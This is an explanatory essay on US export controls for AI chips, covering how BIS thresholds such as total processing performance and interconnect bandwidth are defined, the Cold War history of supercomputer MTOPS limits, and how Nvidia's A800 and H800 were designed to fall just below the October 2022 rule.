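# Why restrictions on AI chips keep producing close substitutes, and what that means for the design of export controls

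## What an AI chip export control measures

An export control is a law that bars sellers from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. The United States grants permission through export licences, each of which lets a particular exporter send a particular item to a particular recipient, often with conditions. Most goods leave the country without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules on which goods need a licence, decides on applications with other agencies, and enforces the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS these powers.

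Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known, such as the H100 and H200, come from the American company Nvidia. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wants these chips to build AI models that could help its military surpass that of the United States, and that such models can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems. Each time BIS tightened the rules, Chinese buyers found substitutes that did much of the same work. Which substitutes they could find depended on what the rule measured and whom it covered.

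### How a licence requirement works

BIS catalogues the items it controls in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. AI chips fall under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Related software and technical knowledge fall under 3D and 3E.

An exporter first checks the chip's data sheet. If the chip's figures reach the thresholds in 3A090, the exporter then checks the destination. For many goods, this means consulting the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, a grid of countries and reasons for control in which an X means that the exporter needs a licence. The main reason for controlling AI chips is "regional stability", and for this control 3A090 lists groups of countries directly instead of using the grid. The most important group is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.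 The rules treat Macau the same way.

The entry covers chips whose figures are high enough, regardless of brand or type. A note to the entry lists graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, programmable logic and custom circuits. The entry excludes less powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain a controlled chip, so buying the chip inside a server does not avoid the controls. Exporters can also ship without a licence if they meet the conditions of a licence exception.

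A licence requirement with a presumption of denial works much like a ban, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026 it moved exports to China of the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a long list of conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, on the reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have some prospect of success.

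### How US rules reach chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others, to make them. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A finished chip may go from Taiwan to a server factory in another Asian country and then to a customer in a third country without entering the United States. An ordinary export law would mostly not apply to these shipments.

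The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US jurisdiction to items made outside the country with US technology or software, or in plants that depend on US equipment. In *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen of these rules, some tied to particular countries, others to companies or goods. Advanced chips have their own rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that BIS kept that rule's worldwide reach when it reorganised its chip controls in November 2026.

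US export controls cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which can require a US licence. An export leaves the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or the use of an item that stays in the same foreign country. The controls can apply even to chips designed in China. Morgan Lewis cites guidance from May 2025 in which BIS warned that certain chips sold in China had probably needed a US licence at some stage of their design or production.

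### Four properties of a chip

BIS cannot check how every buyer will use a chip, so it bases its rules on properties that engineers can measure before the chip ships. The four recurring properties are processing performance, die area, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. Their importance depends on whether the chip is used to train a model or to run it. Training means feeding a model huge amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, after each batch. Running a model, called inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request.

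Processing performance is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, so a chip with twice the processing performance can finish a training run in about half the time, if data reaches it fast enough. When a model runs, processing performance matters most while the chip processes the user's request, because the chip can handle all the words at once.

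Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory, measured in gigabytes per second. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. In training, memory bandwidth keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data. It matters more once the model starts to write an answer, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each one.

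A rough calculation shows how much more a model's speed can depend on memory bandwidth than on processing performance. If a model has 50 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, and uses all of them for every token, the chip must read 100 gigabytes per token. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second can do that 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second. Each token takes about 100 billion operations, so the chip performs 4 trillion operations a second, or about 0.4% of an H200's peak performance. Doubling the processing performance would not speed up the answer. Operators can use much of the idle capacity by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can serve them all, but memory often remains the limit.

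That mismatch has been growing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released since the mid-2000s. The chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which one chip exchanges data with other chips, also measured in gigabytes per second. No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to share their results at every step. If each chip must send 100 gigabytes of corrections to the weights after a batch, a link of 500 gigabytes per second takes a fifth of a second, and a link half as fast takes two fifths. The delay adds up over hundreds of thousands of steps,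 unless programmers arrange for the chips to calculate while they communicate. Running a model requires less interconnect bandwidth if the model fits on one chip or a few than if it has to be spread over many.

Die area is the size, in square millimetres, of the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. It has no direct effect on training or running a model. Regulators use it to calculate performance density, which is processing performance divided by die area and indicates how advanced a chip's design and manufacture are. A high density also points to a small chip that could be used in large numbers to make up for its limited individual power. The 2023 rule counts only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind found in modern processors, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding silicon made with older, planar transistors.

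BIS has used different combinations of these properties over time. The October 2022 rule combined processing performance with interconnect bandwidth, and the October 2023 rule replaced interconnect bandwidth with performance density. In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to its licensing policy for H200-class chips and began requiring applicants to report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with it, and its peak power consumption.

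### Total processing performance

The rules express processing performance through a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined it in 2023 as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and matrix multiplication consists of many such operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input to the multiplication, or in the longer input if they differ. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum of the units' TPPs.

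Manufacturers already count each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so TPP can be calculated more simply by multiplying the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The standard server versions of the H100 and H200 perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). That is more than three times 4,800, the level at which 3A090 has applied since 2023 regardless of the chip's performance density. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

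The speed used to calculate a chip's TPP must be its speed on dense matrices. Nvidia's recent chips can process sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, twice as fast, and the company often advertises that higher speed. Using it gives the H100 a TPP of nearly 32,000, double the value under the rules.

Multiplying by bit length lets BIS compare chips that work at different levels of precision. AI models work fairly well with less precise numbers, so engineers save time by using 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit. On most chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is about 15,832, the same score it gets at 16 bits. In the rule, BIS gives the similar example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300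 trillion at 16. Without this correction, a manufacturer could change a chip's legal status by quoting its speed at another precision.

Halving the bit length does not always double a chip's speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, which performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, about three times as many. Its TPP is 36,000 by the 8-bit figure and 56,000 by the 4-bit figure. The rule takes the highest value, which is 3.54 times the H200's TPP, while the 8-bit figure would give a ratio of only about 2.3. For a buyer whose model does not work well in 4-bit arithmetic, the two chips are closer in performance than their TPPs suggest.

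TPP is also a peak figure that assumes every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle, which rarely happens in practice. Units stand idle while they wait for memory, other chips or badly arranged software, and engineers who train large models often get less than half of the theoretical speed. The peak is still useful to regulators because it comes straight from the manufacturer's documents, is the same for every buyer and doesn't require anyone to agree on a test program first. But chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in use. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but is clearly better for running large models, because it is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory (about 4,800 gigabytes per second against 3,350).

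### Specification, end user and end use

So far, the licence requirement has depended on the chip's specifications. This is called a specification-based control. For example, a chip needs a licence for export to Shanghai only if it is above the threshold in 3A090.

An end-user control depends on who receives or uses the chip. If a company in Ireland has its ultimate parent in Beijing, an exporter needs a licence to send it controlled chips, even though Ireland is a friendly country and the chips will stay there. The best-known example is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for goods others can buy freely.

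An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the chip. Suppose the data centre in Ireland belongs to an Irish company with no Chinese owners but rents a large amount of computing power to a customer in Beijing. Until November 2026, the parent-company rule did not cover that arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for chips that the exporter knows will go to such a data centre. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) Both the parent-company rule and the data-centre rule apply only to chips above the specification lines, so those lines matter even when the licence requirement also depends on who receives the chip or how it will be used.

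The triggers also differ in what the government has to prove. According to Morgan Lewis, an exporter that ships a listed item or sells to a company on the Entity List without the necessary licence has broken the law whether or not it knew. Many other end-user and end-use controls apply only if the exporter had "knowledge", which legally includes having reason to know and being aware of a high probability. An exporter therefore can't avoid liability by ignoring an obvious warning sign.

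### Five ways around a control

A close substitute is a product or service that escapes a control while giving the buyer most of what the controlled chip gave. Buyers and sellers of AI chips have responded to US controls in five ways, most of which came up within the first few years:

- A redesigned chip: the manufacturer lowers whichever property the rule measures and leaves the rest largely alone, as Nvidia did when it slowed the links of the A100 and H100 to make the A800 and H800 for China.
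- Diversion of the original chip: the controlled product reaches the restricted buyer anyway, through intermediaries who conceal where it is going or who will use it.
- Rental abroad: the buyer leaves the chip in a data centre in another country and works with it over a network, which is known as remote access.
- A domestic chip: a company in the restricted country designs its own, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Del Sozzo and colleagues rate only slightly below the H200 in computing performance and memory.
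- Software that gets more from weaker chips: engineers rewrite their programs around the missing property, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did when it trained a model on a few thousand H800s and compensated for their slower links.

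## Supercomputer controls from the Cold War to 2006

The October 2022 rule followed an old method. From the 1980s until well after the Cold War, the United States decided which computers needed an export licence largely by how fast they could calculate. Officials raised the speed limit almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, and in 2006 they stopped using the formula it was based on.

### CoCom and the first limits

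In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western goods and technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's sales. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed official approval.

These controls seem to have worked. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, found few cases in which hostile countries had secretly obtained Western supercomputers. Soviet-built machines did not catch up either. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production, appeared in the mid-1980s with a peak of 94 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) per second.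 The American Cray-1 had reached 160 million a decade earlier.

The old policy became unworkable once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers and many dealers were selling them to anyone who asked. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first group, including the IBM PC-XT, and from then on it had to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

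Japanese companies had also begun to build supercomputers. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports, at first by naming the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS. CoCom broke up in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, keeps common control lists but leaves licensing decisions to each national government.

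### What MTOPS measured

Composite theoretical performance (CTP) was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it by adjusting each processor's peak speed for word length (now called bit length) and combining the results. The adjustment factor was 1/3 + L/96 for a word of L bits, so a 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and an 8-bit operation as five twelfths.

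Those weights favoured short words, whereas under today's TPP an 8-bit operation counts only an eighth as much as a 64-bit one. In the 1990s, makers of cheap processors added multimedia instructions that performed many short operations at once, and the processors' CTP rose sharply although they had become little better at scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the exaggeration at up to a factor of two.

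CTP also left out much of what makes a computer fast. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, collected complaints from officials and manufacturers. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that CTP depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory and the way processors were connected. Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department had already found that computers' real performance varied by a factor of two relative to their CTP.

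### From 195 to 190,000

The limit of 195 MTOPS was soon outdated. By 1993, workstation makers were finding that the law treated their products, powerful desktop computers for engineers, as supercomputers. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government kept fixed thresholds and raised them every few years, and later every few months.

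In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and central Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing.

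The double limit for Tier 3 combined a specification-based control with an end-user control, so exporters had to work out which buyers were military. GAO pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that this could be hard in China without information only the US government had. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In the same period, 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

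Congress responded with a law that required exporters to give notice of sales to Tier 3 above 2,000 MTOPS and officials to inspect the computers afterwards. About 700 inspections were outstanding, according to January 2002 testimony cited in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. The government had dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

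The table gives the limit for China and, from 1996, the rest of Tier 3. Some changes took effect months after the date shown.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | US–Japan definition of a supercomputer | Goodman and colleagues |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition raised after talks with Japan | Goodman and colleagues |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Country tiers introduced | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
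| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Both limits raised | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Limits raised again | GAO |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for all buyers | GAO |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Limit raised for 32-processor servers | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New formula replaces CTP | Bureau of Industry and Security |

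Faster processors explain only part of the limit's nearly sevenfold rise between August 2000 and January 2002. In 2000, officials set the limit just above the 26,000 MTOPS rating of an expected eight-processor computer, or 3,250 per processor. In 2002, they based it on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, or 5,900 per processor. The rating per processor had risen by a factor of 1.8, and the rest of the increase came from using four times as many processors.

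The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would supply 32-processor servers by early 2002. GAO, in *Export Controls* (2002), asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Several others had no plans to, because they saw neither software nor customers for such a machine. Defense officials told GAO that the forecast had come from industry, which had asked for the higher limit. So at least the last of these increases came before the market that was supposed to justify it had developed.

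### A lower and an upper bound

Goodman and colleagues had offered a more careful way to choose the limit. They argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military problems require high-performance computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them. If all three conditions hold, there should be a range of defensible limits, with a lower and an upper bound.

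The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can get despite export controls, either by building it or by obtaining a Western one that the seller cannot track. To judge whether a model could be tracked, Goodman and colleagues considered its size, age, ease of upgrading, number of units sold, whether dealers sold it, and the price of the cheapest version. Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge with two processors for $128,000 and with 18 for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small version below the limit and add processors later without telling anyone. The study assumed that such models escape control about two years after their release, when a second-hand market develops. That put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

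The upper bound depends on which military applications are worth denying to other countries. The researchers asked people who ran US military programs what was the smallest computer that could do the job. One group of applications, including work on acoustic sensors and radar imaging, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, which included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts, began at about 10,000. In 1995 the government could defend a limit between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, because a lower limit would have been unenforceable and a higher one would have allowed exports of computers that could run important military applications.

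This range does not last, because the lower bound rises with every generation of mass-market computers, while the computing power a given application needs stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

If the lower bound rose to 7,500, it would pass the first group of applications. The upper bound would then move to the second group, at 10,000, and the control would continue but cover fewer applications. At 16,000, the lower bound would have passed the second group too. If no new application needed still more power, the government would have no good choice left. Keeping the limit at 7,000 would force American companies to seek licences for computers that the buyer could get anyway, while a limit of 16,000 would be enforceable but would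 no longer deny anyone a known application.

The range can also disappear from the other end, if the world's fastest computers are simply large collections of parts that anyone can buy. The best machine whose export can't be controlled is then as powerful as the best machine of all, which leaves nowhere to set a control threshold.

In 1998 GAO criticised the evidence for the study's lower bound, saying that the study had declared computers uncontrollable without data on how many had leaked or what it would cost to stop them. The companies the researchers asked gave estimates ranging from 200 to several thousand for the number of units at which tracking would become difficult. GAO also found that countries such as China had little unrestricted access to foreign computers above 2,000 MTOPS, because American companies dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.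 But the study's lower bound depended mainly on American computers that their makers could no longer track, and a survey of foreign manufacturers does not show how many of those there were.

The government used the framework selectively. The 1996 limit for military buyers, 2,000 MTOPS, was less than half the study's lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they chose it. The government later raised limits in line with the lower bound but neglected the upper one. GAO counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report justifying a limit at that level discussed only 22.

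In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. They found plenty of military applications, but had trouble finding any that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and still too demanding for computers whose export could not be controlled.

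### Clusters of ordinary processors

A cluster is a group of separate computers networked to work on one problem. Every part can be an ordinary product below the limit, and in the 1990s the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. Goodman and colleagues accepted that no government could control clusters, but they mostly left them out of the lower bound because clusters did some jobs badly.

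The network limited what clusters of workstations could do, because its links were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside an integrated supercomputer. This mattered little when each machine could work alone for a long time, as in image analysis or in running the same calculation on many sets of data. In weather forecasting, where each part of the problem constantly depends on results from neighbouring parts, the processors spent too much time waiting. Many programs ran faster on up to 8 or 12 workstations but gained little from more. In one simulation cited in the study, a cluster of 256 workstations traced air pollution over Los Angeles faster than a 16-processor Cray, but only with a fast network and efficient communication software.

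Networks improved quickly. In 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available parts could reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit the government adopted in August 2000. The fastest mass-market processors at that time had 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, so about 20 of them added up to 70,000 on paper. GAO concluded that export controls built around single machines could not keep this level of computing from China or Russia. The required knowledge had also spread, and an Indian institution on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

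US officials still disagreed about how far clusters could replace a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software did on a finished machine. In 2002 the State Department maintained that clustering had made high-performance computers uncontrollable, while a Defense Department analysis from the previous October had found that clusters did not match a stand-alone machine. GAO added that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers that they had struggled to build themselves. The two departments were each partly right, because whether a cluster could replace a supercomputer depended on how much the processors had to communicate, which CTP did not measure.

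### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted the previous December. It counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak speed of each processor in trillions of these operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specially built supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a computer made of vector processors reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and one made of other processors reached at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

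With these weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security largely gave up controlling ordinary processors and concentrated on expensive special machines. It said the limit took account of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It had also considered counting processors, or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but found that these alternatives raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. APP ignores the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI chips do best, so the 2022 rule needed a different measure.

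The new formula did not settle how to choose the limit. GAO, in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), could not tell from the government's documents why the limit had been set at 0.75. Of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they had compared data from government, industry and intelligence sources, and that listing every possible military use was impractical.

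### Lewis's list of failures

The technology-policy analyst James Lewis, in *H200*, a blog post republished during the debate over selling that chip to China, places the MTOPS controls in a longer series of failures:

- Machine tools: after the Soviet Union used imported tools to make quieter submarine propellers, the United States tightened its controls, and American toolmakers went out of business.
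- Satellites: the United States stopped sending satellites and their parts to China for launch, so Europe developed its own parts and China improved its rockets.
- Encryption: foreign software companies gained ground until the United States lifted most restrictions in 1999.
- Imagery satellites: officials approved so few sales that foreign manufacturers took the market.
- Drones: the United States refused to sell to Turkey, which built a successful drone industry of its own.

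Lewis argues that under the computer controls, buyers combined weaker chips and officials had to keep raising the limit, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The first two points fit the record well. For the third, the best parallel in Goodman and colleagues' study is India, where engineers designed their own supercomputers partly because of the conditions attached to foreign ones. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, built from 64 commercial Western processors.

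Lewis's list is less convincing as a general law. He mostly shows that American companies lost sales, not that the target country went without the technology. He gives little evidence that the controls caused the losses, and he chose the cases because the controls had failed. He does name one success, the control of knowledge needed to build parts for military jet engines. Controls on computers also worked, at least up to the 1980s. Because computers were controllable for decades and then stopped being so, asking what changed is more useful than looking for a general law.

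### How AI chips compare

The number of manufacturers, which people often cite, only partly explains the difference. Many companies made computers in the 1990s, while very few make leading AI chips. But American companies and their licensees supplied nearly all the microprocessors that mattered in the 1990s, and control still failed because they sold the same processors in ordinary workstations and personal computers, by the tens of thousands each month, often through dealers. Having few manufacturers helps a regulator only if those manufacturers know where their products go.

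AI chips are further from the mass market than the processors India used in its Param supercomputer. An H200 has high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other chips, which ordinary computers lack, and most buyers install it in data centres. Gaming chips do the same kind of arithmetic, but a cluster built from them has slower links and less memory per chip. India could buy its processors on the open market, but a country cut off from AI chips has to design its own and find an advanced foundry to make them. US rules also cover foreign foundries that rely on American equipment. Huawei's Ascend chips show that a country can still produce its own, but doing so is much harder than building a supercomputer from purchased processors.

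In other respects, AI chips are harder to control than the old supercomputers. They are small enough to carry. Computer companies in 1995 expected to lose track of their machines once there were between 200 and several thousand units, and a single training cluster can contain more chips than that. Clustering was an awkward workaround in the 1990s but is now the normal way to train a model. A limit on individual chips therefore restrains a cluster only by making it more expensive, since the buyer needs more chips, more communication between them and more electricity.

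The upper bound also behaves differently for AI. The computing power needed to design a basic nuclear weapon does not grow, so ordinary computers eventually provided it. A company that wants to train the best AI model needs roughly as much computing power as its rivals, and that amount rises as chips improve. A control meant to keep China behind can therefore stay useful as long as the restricted chips improve at least as fast as the substitutes. But a control meant to prevent a particular military use, like the old supercomputer controls, stops working once the necessary model runs well on chips that anyone can buy.

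## October 2022: the first AI chip rule and the A800 and H800

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued the first general export controls on AI chips. The MTOPS formula and its 2006 successor had rated computers by arithmetic speed alone. The new rule also counted how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, because the drafters worried most about chips working together in large clusters. A month later, Chinese server makers were advertising an Nvidia chip that calculated just as fast as the restricted one but exchanged data a third more slowly, and BIS took a year to change the rule.

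### Two thresholds joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created the entry 3A090 for the controlled chips. A chip fell under it only if it met both of these conditions:

- Interconnect bandwidth: the chip has, or is "programmable to have", a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The figure adds up both directions and all inputs and outputs, except those to the chip's working memory.
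- Processing performance: the chip reaches at least 4,800 on the measure that later rules call TPP.

Exporters took both figures from the highest claims in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A chip that reached both thresholds needed a licence for China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Chips below either threshold fell under a less restrictive entry, 3A991, and most Chinese companies could buy them without a licence. The rule also included an end-use control on items for supercomputers in China.

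Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, almost exactly matched both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the performance threshold. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. The match is so close that the drafters almost certainly based the thresholds on the A100's specifications.

| Chip | Processing performance (TPP) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Controlled in October 2022? |
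|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

The rule restricted a chip only if it met both a processing performance threshold and a data transfer threshold of 600 gigabytes per second, so it set no ceiling on the performance of chips with slower links. The H800 could therefore go to China although it calculated more than three times as fast as the A100, which could not. The gap would also have widened over time. If 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the best chip with links below the threshold gains about 60% a year, and the rule would have allowed each new one to be exported.

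### Why the drafters counted the links

In the preamble, BIS expressed concern about very large systems. China was building exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, and had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030. The military and surveillance uses that BIS listed do not depend on a single chip.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs the reasoning behind the two-part test. The drafters assumed that a country's AI capability depended on the power of each chip and on how many chips it could connect. They also wanted to restrict only the most advanced products and leave American companies the rest of the Chinese market. The test did this by covering only powerful chips with fast links to other chips. It spared fast gaming cards, for example, because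 they lack those links.

According to CSIS, the rule's drafters underestimated how far a buyer could get with a larger number of weaker chips, and they put too much weight on interconnect bandwidth, which manufacturers could easily change. CSIS adds that manufacturers could have sold chips with configurable speeds and let customers raise the speeds later. That criticism is weaker, since the words "programmable to have" in the rule already covered such chips.

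The drafters' measure also missed its target because of how clusters are built. Engineers usually put eight AI chips in a server and connect them by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. Data travels between servers through much slower network cards. In 2022 a good card carried 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second, in each direction. A limit of 600 gigabytes per second therefore slowed the traffic inside each server but not the traffic between servers, which is what turns a few hundred servers into a supercomputer. To restrict traffic between servers, BIS would have needed a limit close to the speed of an ordinary expansion slot, which would have covered a great many chips unrelated to AI.

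Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS and earlier worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department, describes officials' expectations in *DeepSeek* (2025), his testimony to the House Science Committee. Government sources told him that officials knew the rule would stop sales of the A100 and the coming H100, and expected Chinese customers to fall back on the 2017 V100. Officials did consider that Nvidia might design a chip for China that exceeded one threshold and stayed below the other, but they assumed this would take several years, as a new AI chip usually does. Instead, Chinese customers could soon buy the H800, which had almost eight times the processing performance of the V100.

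### How an A100 became an A800

Nvidia could already switch off parts of a finished chip, so it did not need a new one. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and few chips are made without a flaw, so designers include spare circuits. After manufacture, testers find the faulty parts and disconnect them by blowing fuses, tiny conductors on the chip that a burst of current permanently breaks. They then sort the chips by what still works, a practice known as binning, and the company sells each grade as a different product. For example, the H100's silicon has 144 blocks of arithmetic circuits. Nvidia enables 132 of them in the standard server version and 114 in a cheaper version on a plug-in card.

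Industry sources told Allen that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s to slow the links. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, so the A800's 400 gigabytes per second equal eight of them. Nothing else important changed. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide for server buyers, lists the same 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second as the A100, and a memory bandwidth of about 2,000 gigabytes per second. So a model that fits on one chip runs just as fast on an A800 as on an A100.

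Using fuses to set the limit also allowed the A800 to pass the legal test. A software limit would have failed because the chip could still have been programmed to reach 600 GB/s. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune.

This method costs very little because the wafers, packaging factories and software stay the same. Nvidia could even use A100s with a few faulty links, which it would otherwise have had to sell as a different product. It also had a head start, since the US government had ordered it in August 2022 to stop selling the A100 and H100 to China without a licence. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. By early November, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, the large Chinese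 server makers Inspur and H3C already had products with the A800.

Nvidia left some room below the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that the company was saving the space between 400 and 600 gigabytes per second for a faster model the next year. Part of the gap is explained by the rule itself, which counted all inputs and outputs, including the connection between the chip and the rest of the server. On the A800, that connection adds about 64 gigabytes per second, for a total of about 464. Nvidia could still have gone somewhat higher, since ten links instead of eight would have brought the total to about 564, which is under the limit.

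### The H800, and whether it had 300 or 400

Nvidia had followed with the H800 by March 2023. It needed slightly more work than the A800, and Allen describes it as a minor re-engineering of the H100. The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800.

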